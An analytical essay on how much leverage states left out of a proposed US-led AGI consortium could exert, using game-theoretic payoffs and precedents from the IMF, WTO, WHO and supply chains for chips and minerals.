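Suppose the founder withdraws model access worth $100 million a year from a country in good standing and sells the capacity to someone else for the same sum. A formal complaint would cost the country $10 million in diplomatic effort and lost goodwill. Leaving and using a rival's model would make it $30 million better off than staying and accepting the loss. The founder values the country's continued cooperation at $150 million.

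If the founder refuses to restore access, the country will leave, and the founder will have only the $100 million. If the founder restores access, it loses the $100 million but keeps cooperation worth $150 million, so it gives in. The country ends up with $90 million after the cost of complaining, three times what it would have got by leaving.

Now let the founder need the country less, while everything else stays the same.

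| Value of the country's cooperation | Founder's payoff if it restores access | Founder's payoff if it refuses and the country leaves | Founder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $150 million | $100 million | Restores access |
| $110 million | $110 million | $100 million | Restores access |
| $80 million | $80 million | $100 million | Refuses |

Voice fails if the country's cooperation is worth $100 million or less, even though its case is as good as before and it can leave just as easily. Knowing this, the country would leave at once without complaining and save the $10 million that complaining costs.

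The founder can also refuse a country whose cooperation it badly needs if the country would lose by leaving. Suppose cooperation is again worth $150 million to the founder, but the rival's model is no longer available and leaving would make the country $20 million worse off than staying. The founder can now keep both the $100 million and the cooperation, a total of $250 million, because the country will stay even if the founder refuses.

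The game allows only full restoration or none, but real negotiators could agree to restore part of the access. In the case where cooperation is worth $80 million to the founder and leaving is worth $30 million to the country, the founder could restore access worth $60 million. It would then keep $40 million plus the cooperation, for a total of $120 million, compared with $100 million if the country left. The country would also do better, with $60 million instead of $30 million. A state with modest leverage can therefore win something if it asks for less than its cooperation is worth.

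The country could also be bluffing. If the founder does not know whether the country can leave, it must choose between giving in, which brings $150 million, and refusing, which brings $250 million if the country is bluffing and $100 million if it is not. Giving in is better only if the founder thinks the chance of a real departure is above two-thirds, or above about 91% when cooperation is worth $110 million. Clark and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can help people who have no way out, provided that they do nothing to reveal that they are trapped. An excluded government that had closed its own AI programme and moved its hospitals onto the consortium's models would find it hard to keep the founder uncertain.

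In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit at all. It doesn't take it from citizens it needs if they can leave, so the most powerful citizens never have to complain. This formalizes the earlier point about the Security Council, where voting records don't show which drafts were softened in advance. A state's silence in a consortium could therefore be a sign of either great strength or complete weakness.

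The power to leave or withhold does not automatically protect others who lack it. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments treated industries with sophisticated technology well because the skilled people in them had other options, but preyed on the rest of the population. A concession the founder makes to stop one excluded state from leaving will help the others only if it takes the form of a general rule.

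### Why the World Bank moved faster than the IMF

States often complain about their standing in international bodies, and some get satisfaction much sooner than others. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* explains the difference by how much competition a body faces. Many governments, charities and banks can give development aid, so a state that is unhappy with the World Bank can work through someone else. Handling financial crises requires a body to monitor the whole world, raise very large sums at short notice and take the blame for unpopular conditions. Few bodies other than the IMF can do this, so its members have less to threaten it with.

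The two institutions make a good comparison because they have the same members and similar rules. In the early 1980s Japan, by then the world's second-largest economy, demanded more votes, more Japanese staff and more respect for its ideas about development in both, and threatened to withhold money if it did not get them. It achieved its aims much faster at the World Bank. Lipscy's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) tested the argument statistically and found that bargaining over the two institutions had diverged sharply, as he expected.

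Paying a large share of an organization's budget is not enough to give a member's voice force when the member has nowhere else to go. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20% of the UN's regular budget but had no permanent seats on the Security Council. China and Russia, which had permanent seats, paid 3.2% and 1.6%. Japan and Germany kept paying because no other body could give them a comparable role in decisions about war.

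Competition has done less for China at the World Bank than it did for Japan, and China's votes there still lag behind its economy. Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025) describes a formula, agreed in 2018, that bases shares 80% on the size of the economy and 20% on contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, which favours rich donors. Existing shareholders also have the right to keep their share when the Bank raises capital, so any of them can block its own dilution. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, still held 41% of the votes at the IMF, according to World Inequality Database (2026).

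One explanation that fits both cases is that Japan, as an American ally, was asking Washington for less than China is. A state may have the same alternatives as another and still fail because it asks the other side to give up more. In the game, the other side would have to give back a larger benefit for the same L.

The designers of AGI consortia want few rivals or none, and both Forethought's plan and MAGIC restrict who may train frontier models. Lipscy's argument implies that the better such a design worked, the more easily the founder could ignore the members, because they would have fewer alternatives. An excluded state would give up much of its leverage by accepting good standing. Accepting might still be right, since a race could be worse, but the state should ask for more in return than it would for joining an ordinary club.

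### Threats from China, India and Brazil

Besides resigning, a member can hurt an institution by breaking its rules, blocking its decisions, withdrawing support or building a competitor (Kruck and Zangl 2020, *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts*). Zangl and colleagues (2016), in *Imperfect adaptation*, argue that rising powers win changes if they can undermine an institution and convince others that they will. The study covers one success at the WTO and one at the IMF.

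At the WTO, a few members traditionally settled the outline of a deal before the rest saw it. This inner group, known as the Quad, was the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada. In 2003 India and Brazil led a coalition of developing countries, the G20, against a joint American and European proposal on farm trade. A ministerial meeting in Cancún that September ended without agreement. Since the WTO works by consensus, the coalition could keep blocking a deal. India and Brazil soon joined the United States, the European Union and Australia in a new inner group, and a later group of four dropped Australia. Japan objected to being left out but could no longer prevent it.

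Zangl and colleagues list 23 members of the G20, including Bolivia, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. These countries helped make the threat serious, but India and Brazil got the seats and spoke for everyone else. China had a larger economy than either but did not get a seat. It had joined the WTO only in 2001 and avoided conflict with the established members, so economic weight without a threat earned it little in this case. The new group that India and Brazil joined did not produce a deal. The two countries had gained a say in what was proposed and kept the ability to block it, but they could not make the United States and Europe agree to what they wanted.

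China was bolder at the IMF. The Fund monitors members' economies for signs of trouble, and before the 2008 financial crisis it concentrated on developing countries and exchange rates. China wanted it to examine rich countries' financial systems just as closely. According to Kruck and Zangl, China threatened in 2012 to disengage from the Fund's efforts to contain the crisis, and the United States agreed to more even-handed monitoring.

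It is hard to say how much of this the threat achieved by itself. A crisis that began in American banks had already strengthened China's argument. The IMF's staff officially recognised that rich countries' financial sectors could cause instability, and in 2010 they called for reforms that went further than China's demands. The United States was therefore conceding a point it had partly lost. Both cases also involve countries with enormous markets, so they are better evidence of what India or China could win from an AGI consortium than of what Malawi could.

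Kruck and Zangl note that threats improve the terms of any agreement but make agreement less likely. Challengers can also shame their opponents, persuade them, or offer concessions in return for their consent. India made such a concession in 2008, when it accepted international inspections in return for being treated in practice as a nuclear power. Brazil shamed the United States for opposing easier WTO patent rules on essential medicines, and members adopted the rules in 2001. That looks like a success for argument without a threat to leave, though Brazil could also make some of the drugs itself and had threatened to do so.

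### Indonesia withholds its viruses

The most encouraging case for excluded states is Indonesia's experience with bird flu. For decades countries had sent influenza samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which used them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. By early 2007 more people had died of the H5N1 strain in Indonesia than in any other country. Its government then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Indonesia had supplied the virus free, but it might not be able to afford the vaccine, and rich countries' orders might use up the supply.

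Indonesia stopped sending samples. It also had an alternative, at least on paper, in a memorandum with the American company Baxter to provide samples in return for help producing vaccine. Vaccine makers and rich governments needed up-to-date samples because the virus kept changing, and Indonesia had strains nobody else could supply. In the terms of the game, Indonesia could credibly withhold something the other side badly wanted.

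Critics accused Indonesia of putting everyone at risk, including its own people. They had a point, because a pandemic detected late would have hurt poor countries most. But earlier appeals to fairness had not changed the system, and Indonesia's refusal led to four years of negotiations among WHO's members.

WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The framework is not a treaty, but companies that receive virus samples must sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating a share, normally about 10%, of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserving a similar share at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to producers in developing countries. Companies that use the WHO network also together pay about $28 million a year, half its running costs. By 2020 the contracts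 covered more than 400 million doses.

Indonesia's leverage produced a rule that also covered countries with no leverage. WHO can send the vaccine wherever the need is greatest, including to countries that supplied no samples. The companies agreed to give up vaccine they could have sold at a high price in an emergency, so the rule would count as a constraint if they delivered. Indonesia had claimed sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory, but the framework gave it no general right to decide who could use them or to share in patents.

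The vaccine commitments have never been tested. The last influenza pandemic was in 2009, before the framework existed, when WHO distributed about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst had passed. Covid-19 did not test the commitments either, because the framework does not cover coronaviruses. But it did reveal a weakness in relying on contracts with companies, which is that a government can stop even a willing company from keeping its promise. In March 2021 India held back most exports of Covid-19 vaccine, including doses that an Indian manufacturer had agreed to supply to COVAX, the international programme for poorer countries.

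Technology has also reduced the value of physical samples. When a new strain, H7N9, appeared in China in 2013, researchers in the United States used the genetic sequence China had published to build a virus for vaccine production within days, without waiting for a sample to arrive. A country that publishes sequences freely may have little left to withhold, and the 2011 framework covers sequences much less clearly than samples.

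In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement meant to extend the bargain to other diseases. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, due in May 2026. Developing countries pressed for standard contracts that would bind every company using samples or sequences, while several governments with large drug industries resisted some of the obligations. States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect. Even with the annex adopted on time, the 20% commitment was unlikely to bind anyone by late 2026.

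The United States withdrew from the negotiations in January 2025. Later that year it began to offer African governments its own health agreements, and drafts tied American aid to sharing samples with the United States. If enough governments accept, Washington will have much of what the shared system would provide, without any obligations to WHO. States that withhold something many others also have commonly face this danger, because the powerful side can look for the one that needs money most.

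### How the US and Europe closed the Uruguay Round

Dominant states can leave too. The political scientist Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines how trade negotiators reached agreements when any state could formally block a decision. He found that weaker states had real influence at the start of a negotiating round, when powerful states needed them to attend and to reveal their preferences. At the end of the round, the states with the largest markets used their power to settle the terms.

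The Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986 to 1994) created the WTO. The United States and the European Community (EC), the EU's forerunner, wanted new rules on patents, services and investment, but many developing countries did not. In the previous round, these countries had declined to sign several agreements and still benefited from lower tariffs, because the old trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), required members to treat one another equally.

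The US and the EC ended this choice by putting all the new agreements into a single package, joining the WTO on those terms, and then withdrawing from the old GATT treaty. A country that refused the package would lose its right under that treaty to equal treatment in the world's two largest markets. Steinberg reports that American trade officials privately called the plan "the power play". Developing countries signed. They got extra time to introduce the patent rules, and some gained from promises on textiles and farm trade, but they had not been free to keep the terms they already had.

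Nobody outvoted them, and on paper every member could have withheld its consent to the end. But consent was worth very little once the old agreement no longer included the markets that had made it valuable. Steinberg's account adds a detailed example to Gruber's theory of states that can go ahead alone, and shows that a veto protects a state only while the powerful members stay in the organisation where the veto applies.

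Excluded states might spend years winning a good rule on access to an AGI consortium's models. If the founder could then take the technology to a new project with a few partners, the rule would no longer cover the best models.

### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Threats to leave international bodies have not always worked. In 1984 the United States threatened to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, where each country has one vote and the US often lost. It demanded that major decisions require the support of the largest contributors. The other members refused, and the US left. An American official predicted that withdrawal would speed up reform, but Lipscy notes that serious reform came only in 1999, under a new director general. Brazil also left the League of Nations in 1926 over a permanent seat on the Council. It turned down a compromise and never came back, and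 the League continued without it.

President Trump has moved to withdraw the US from far more international bodies and agreements in his second term. He ordered withdrawal from WHO on his first day in office, and it took effect in January 2026, with about $260 million in American dues unpaid. The US left the Paris climate agreement the same month. It rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies and treaties, 31 of them part of the UN, including the treaty under which governments negotiate on climate change.

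The US had been WHO's largest contributor, and in May 2025 the remaining members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion. They also agreed to pay 20% more in regular dues. They did not accept American terms to bring the US back. Several of these withdrawals look more like decisions that membership was not worth having than like bargaining. In the game, a player whose exit payoff is high enough leaves without complaining, even if a complaint would have succeeded.

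The US has been more careful with trade. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Global Economic Governance in a Fragmented World* judges an American withdrawal from the WTO possible but unlikely, because it would damage core American economic interests and strengthen China's relative influence. The US has preferred to weaken the organisation from inside by blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals body. That body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can appeal and leave the case unresolved. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (2024), a study of American trade policy, describes a wider move from organisations open to most states to smaller, exclusive clubs, with separate trade deals replacing some WTO business.

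### Whose departure would hurt more?

The American record suggests that a dominant state's exit is most effective when the state takes the valuable part of the institution with it. In trade, the US and the EC left the old treaty and took their markets with them, so everyone else had to follow. When the US left UNESCO and WHO, it took mainly its money and expertise. The other members had fewer resources but could carry on, so they had less reason to give in.

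An AGI consortium would be closer to the trade case if the founder controlled the models. Suppose excluded states had won a rule worth $100 million a year to them, and the founder wanted it removed. If the founder left, those states would lose model access worth $2 billion. The founder would do slightly better alone than under the rule, so its threat to leave would be credible, and the states would give up the rule. The founder might never have to state the threat, because officials who fear losing their most important member have a reason to drop a proposal before it reaches a vote.

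The founder's partners could make its threat to leave less credible. When the United States left the old trade treaty, the move was powerful because the EC, an equally large market, left with it. If Japan, the Netherlands and the other founders refused to follow the United States out of a consortium, the United States would have to replace what they provided, and the outsiders would be left with more than an empty organisation. On legitimacy, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung similarly argues that secondary states, especially liberal middle powers, can withhold the support that great powers need from followers.

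Most excluded states cannot do much damage by leaving on their own. If one country in 150 left, the founder would lose a small market, a signature, and perhaps nothing else it would miss. A hundred leaving together would be more serious, but each would have a reason to stay and accept a private offer. Indonesia had leverage on its own in 2007 because it had something the other side could not easily get elsewhere.

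## What could excluded states withhold from an AGI consortium?

An American-led AGI project would need advanced chips, the machines that make them, minerals, electricity, customers and skilled people. It would also want other states to follow its safety rules. Forethought suggests that if the United States preferred to build AGI alone, other countries could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, supply China instead, bar their citizens from working on American AI, close their markets to it, or start a project of their own. They could also buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in a joint project. Forethought concedes many of these threats look unlikely today, but it expects governments to act differently once they believe AGI is close and could leave them powerless.

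Most of the states that could make the strongest threats would be inside the consortium. Forethought includes the four chip-supply countries among the founders because they have "hard power". If states become founders partly because of their power to refuse, a state's exclusion is a sign that its refusal would do less harm.

Founding membership would also change which countries that power threatens. Forethought suggests that chip suppliers might agree to sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project, and to sell nothing to countries that are not in good standing. The Netherlands could restrain Washington before the deal by threatening to withhold its machines, but afterwards its control over them would help Washington discipline other countries.

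The selection is not perfect, since Taiwan, China, the main mineral producers and the Gulf states would all start outside the consortium. These are the excluded states most likely to have real leverage.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The founder could not replace these suppliers quickly. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and did not reach volume production there until the end of 2024, even with its own expertise and the American government's support. A newcomer would presumably need longer.

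Taiwan therefore holds more of what the project needs than any other excluded state. But it relies on the United States for weapons and help against a Chinese attack, so cutting off supplies would probably hurt Taiwan more than the United States. In autumn 2025 Taiwan rejected an American suggestion that half the chips the United States needs should come from American factories. In January 2026 it accepted a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and each new factory in Arizona reduces what Taiwan could withhold.

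In 2025 Taiwan used chips as a threat against South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan announced limits on chip exports in September and suspended them two days later, when South Africa asked for talks. Chips gave Taiwan leverage over another excluded state, but it could not easily use that leverage against its protector, the United States.

Most governments depend on the United States, rather than the reverse, because they need American chips. In late 2026, members of Congress were negotiating over bills to track Nvidia's AI chips abroad and tighten export limits, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly supported, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

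### China's rare earths and Congo's cobalt

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in some chips. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. Some car factories ran out of magnets within weeks. In the truce that followed, the United States lifted restrictions it had recently placed on sales of chip-design software to China.

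China announced wider controls that October, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. It suspended them for a year after Trump met President Xi on 30 October. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Washington had justified this technology control on national security grounds, so by the standard used here, China's threat constrained the United States. This is the clearest example from 2025 or 2026 of a state outside Forethought's founding group making the United States change course.

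Such leverage weakens with use, because buyers look for other suppliers. Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60% after China interrupted supplies in 2010, but this took more than a decade. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials, which plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. A chip project could also stockpile gallium, since it needs only a little. China's hold over magnets may therefore be strong for several years but not permanent.

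The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines over 70% of the world's cobalt. It banned exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled. The government wanted a higher price, not a say in anyone's decisions. Cobalt matters more for batteries than for AI, and Chinese companies refine most of it, so Congo could not have aimed the ban precisely at the United States.

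Congo used its minerals differently when it wanted protection. Early in 2025 it offered the United States access to them in return for help against the M23 rebels, and the two governments signed a partnership in December. Within a week the rebels took the city of Uvira, though they soon announced that they would withdraw at Washington's request. Congo had gained some American attention by offering its minerals, but not dependable security.

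Rich buyers are also organising to reduce their dependence on such suppliers. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* describes minerals, energy, computing and chipmaking as AI's "physical backbone" and calls for "trusted collaboration" to secure them. A mineral producer on good terms with such a group could win investment from it, but the group would depend less on any one producer.

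### Electricity and data-centre sites

The Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy, and can build quickly. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, the output of five large nuclear reactors. AI companies want that capacity, but Forethought's plan would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If those countries could supply enough power, the founder would not need the Gulf. If building there were slower, the Gulf's advantage would last until they had built the necessary power stations and transmission lines.

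The UAE has bargained with offers rather than threats. It promised large investments in the United States, and a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributed a later relaxation of American chip controls to Emirati support in the conflict with Iran. These offers got the UAE chips, which is more than most excluded states can hope for. But because the chips come under an American licence, Washington can also use them to pressure the UAE.

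In 2025 an open threat over electricity came from Canada, which would be a founder of the consortium Forethought proposes. In March the province of Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the power it sold to three American states, then suspended it the next day after Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium. The United States could respond in the same way to a threat to withhold an input from an AGI consortium, by threatening an unrelated industry.

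### Customers

Every excluded state could withhold some customers, although the European Union, India, Japan and Brazil have far more than most. Losing those customers would hurt the founder more when it has idle chips, because it would lose the profit from selling to them. When chips are scarce, it can sell the capacity Brazil would have bought to someone else.

Small markets have sometimes affected an AI company's conduct. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. The company restricted the image feature within days, and both countries restored access after it promised further safeguards. British and Californian authorities were investigating Grok at the same time, so the change cannot be credited to the two bans alone. It was also a small concession for xAI,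 much smaller than a founder would make by giving excluded states votes or access to its best model.

The American government has also retaliated when foreign governments imposed costs on American technology companies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology firms, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. An excluded state that closed its market to the consortium would have to expect a similar response and do without the consortium's models.

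### Skilled people

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates those countries' leverage because it includes people who left them long ago. A government can attract these researchers back with good funding and a project they believe in, as the blueprint proposes, but it cannot easily order them home. If it banned its citizens from working on American AI, as Forethought suggests it might threaten to do, some would change citizenship and others would never forgive the government.

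The founder could not replace its best researchers within months, since training one takes years. But it could raise salaries, recruit from countries without a ban and let AI systems do more of the work. The United States did not seem afraid of losing foreign talent in September 2025, when it put a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, most of which go to Indians. India objected but did not threaten to keep its engineers at home. China had more control over its researchers, and earlier that year it reportedly advised its leading researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

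### Consent to safety rules

The consortium would want every other state to refrain from dangerous training runs and to stop others from carrying them out on its territory. Consent to these limits is the one thing on the list that every state can withhold, and no other country can give it on that state's behalf. If a state refuses, the founder can only go without its consent or force it to comply.

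How much the consortium needs an excluded country's consent depends on what that country could do if it refused. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. That leaves roughly 5% for everyone else, including Britain, Japan and the other founders outside the EU. On these figures, refusal by China would matter a great deal and refusal by Paraguay very little.

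A small state could still cause trouble by letting a rival build a data centre on its territory, sheltering people who had stolen model weights, or ignoring chip smuggling. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips after pressure from Washington, which was worried that the chips were reaching China. The cooperation of a country with no frontier AI company can therefore be valuable. But a government that openly threatened to tolerate smuggling would invite export controls on itself. Carrying out the threat would also make the world more dangerous, including for its own citizens, so making it would weaken the government's case for a seat on the board. No government appears to have made such a threat openly in 2025 or 2026.

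### Twenty countries ask for control

States that have little power alone might have more together. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on the most advanced AI models, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds.

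A broad group of countries signed the statement, including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Singapore and the UAE, as well as Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, which are four of the nine founders in Forethought's plan. The founders' signatures matter because, under the plan's voting rules, excluded states could block a major decision only with a founder on their side. The statement also asks for oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

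But the signatories do not threaten to withhold anything if companies or governments ignore them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and does not create an agency or testing regime, or define the thresholds. Britain, France, the United States and China were not among the original signatories. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* adds that India did not sign either, and warns that the UN's rules on conduct in cyberspace are still voluntary two decades after work on them began.

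More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October. Other initiatives have had the same weakness. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call, promising shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked means of enforcement. At the end of that month, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. By then the American companies had repeatedly asked for limits, but *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

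### What would hold a coalition together?

In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members withhold access to their combined markets from AI companies that don't follow safety rules. Companies would have to pass tests before deployment and accept independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on an agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

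Suppose 20 governments threaten to close their markets unless the founder accepts tests that would cost it $60 billion in delayed sales. Each market earns the founder $5 billion, so it would lose $100 billion if all 20 closed, and it does better to accept the tests. But suppose each government would privately settle for $1 billion in discounted chips or lower tariffs, because it too would suffer without the models. If the founder buys off nine of them for a total of $9 billion, the other 11 markets are worth only $55 billion, less than the cost of the tests. The founder will then refuse the tests, and the remaining 11 governments will probably give up rather than go without AI for nothing.

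The 20 governments would therefore need a way to stop one another from making separate deals. The EU has one, because a product rule in EU law applies in all 27 member states and Greece cannot offer an exemption from it. A looser group could write its rule into a treaty that took effect only when enough large markets had joined, so that no country had to go first. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer needed at least 11 ratifications from states or regional organisations that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those gases, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A coalition on AI could also pay the members that would suffer most from losing access, since they would settle for the least in a separate deal.

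How strong a threat must be also depends on the size of the demand. Forethought argues that threats against the United States need not be very credible, because its plan would require so little of Washington. A modest threat might be enough if the 20 governments asked only for tests that American companies were already requesting, but to win half the votes they would need a threat that could hold up despite many private offers.

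A safety coalition would also pursue only part of what excluded states want. A well-tested model is safer for everyone, but testing would not give Kenya a vote or guarantee it access. Japan and South Korea, which LaForge and Orr want in the coalition, would already have seats and votes as founders in Forethought's plan, so they might stop applying pressure once the models were safe enough for them.

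### The Kyoto Vision

The United States showed in October 2026 how easily it could attract support for its own agenda. At a meeting in Japan, 16 other countries, including Argentina, Chile, Indonesia, Italy, Poland and Greece, endorsed its "Super Intelligence" initiative, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, according to IANS. They made pledges on computing and research funding and promised to invest in talented students.

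IANS mentions no seats, votes or other decision rights for the 16 countries, and no American promise to supply them with models or chips. Each government pledged to support research, much of which it could do without American permission. The arrangement offers excluded states less than good standing in Forethought's plan, which at least includes money and a right to buy access to some models.

On 22 September, Trump announced that his government would call AI "super intelligence" and said he hoped other nations would do the same. Less than two weeks later, 16 of them endorsed a declaration that used the term. This gave the United States a little legitimacy, and it gave up nothing visible in return.

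Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the UAE signed the Kyoto Vision only weeks after signing the Finnish and Norwegian statement. A country can consistently want both safer AI and better-funded science, but their signatures suggest that Washington could offer members of a safety coalition something attractive without asking them to leave it. The Kyoto Vision was one text for everyone rather than a set of private bargains. If the United States later made real benefits conditional on dropping a demand for tests, it would already have a forum in which to offer them.

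### China's alternative

A state with a good alternative to the consortium can ask for more. One possible alternative is China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The members now include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

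On paper, WAICO is more open than Forethought's consortium, since it claims that any state may join. Its council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives no voting rule and describes the organisation as still settling its leadership and governance. Equal votes would give Togo more formal power than it could hope for under Forethought's plan. But China would still supply most of the technology and money, so smaller members would face the same question of whether they could constrain a dominant founder.

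The benefits are modest so far. At the launch, President Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if only WAICO's other 36 members shared the training places, each would get fewer than 30 a year on average. Cambodia's prime minister asked at the launch for broader access to advanced models and computing power, which suggests he thought his country had too little of both.

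RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI among WAICO's stated functions. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will shape those standards together or adopt China's. A commentary from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) called China's bid for leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

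The table compares the three groups that states could join in 2026.

| | Call for Control | Kyoto Vision | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Finland and Norway | United States | China |
| Countries | 20 at launch | 17 | 37 |
| Forethought's founders among them | Australia, Canada, Germany, Netherlands | United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea | None |
| Main subject | Testing and oversight | Scientific research | Access, training and standards |
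| Say over American AI | None | None | None |

Kazakhstan belongs to all three, and its president also offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia. Membership of several groups can help a small state learn what each side would offer, and it keeps the others unsure which side the state might choose. But it poses little threat when no group asks its members to choose. Kazakhstan would gain more leverage if US officials feared losing something specific, such as its uranium or a site for a data centre.

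### A project without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues propose a stronger outside option, in which middle-sized economies pool computing power, data and researchers to build frontier models together, as European countries built Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. They argue that depending on American or Chinese AI exposes countries to data theft, interruptions of service and worse terms of trade, while avoiding it could leave them behind. The partner countries would pursue promising methods that do not require matching American scale, and sell reliable models to industries that need to trust their AI.

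The difficulty is scale, since the United States has about 15 times the EU's computing capacity. According to the blueprint, keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) finds that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain and that its strategies do not match the stakes. Two people worked on both papers, so the difference may be one of emphasis. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* describes what Europe has now, while the blueprint describes what a larger group might achieve if it acted together.

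Actual cooperation is still small. The private partners in EFAI, the new European laboratory, have committed the equivalent of €160 million a year. In April, the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) announced closer work on AI and high-performance computing. Neither comes near the $1 trillion cost of Forethought's training run.

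A rival project might improve its members' bargaining position even before it caught up with the consortium, as Europe's Symphonie satellites did in the Intelsat negotiations. But the states best able to build it include Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and the United States could offer them founding seats in its own consortium. If they accepted, the rival project would lose much of its money and talent, leaving its remaining members with a weaker alternative to the consortium. Even if the project survived, most poor states would be outsiders there too, unless its founders gave them better terms.

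### How far behind are open-weight models?

A poor country can already download open-weight models without a vote or a treaty, and nobody can later take its copies away. China has promoted its cheap open models as a public good, and a state can use them without joining WAICO.

The value of open-weight models as an outside option depends on how far they trail the best models. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, trailed American models by an average of seven months. Both estimates predate the models of late 2026. A delay of three to seven months would matter little to a hospital that wants help with medical records, but it could be decisive in cyber defence.

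Such estimates also cover only models that companies have made available. According to Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed by November 2026 that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. If the founder kept its best models for its own use and sold only weaker ones, excluded states could nearly match the best public models while remaining far behind the founder's own.

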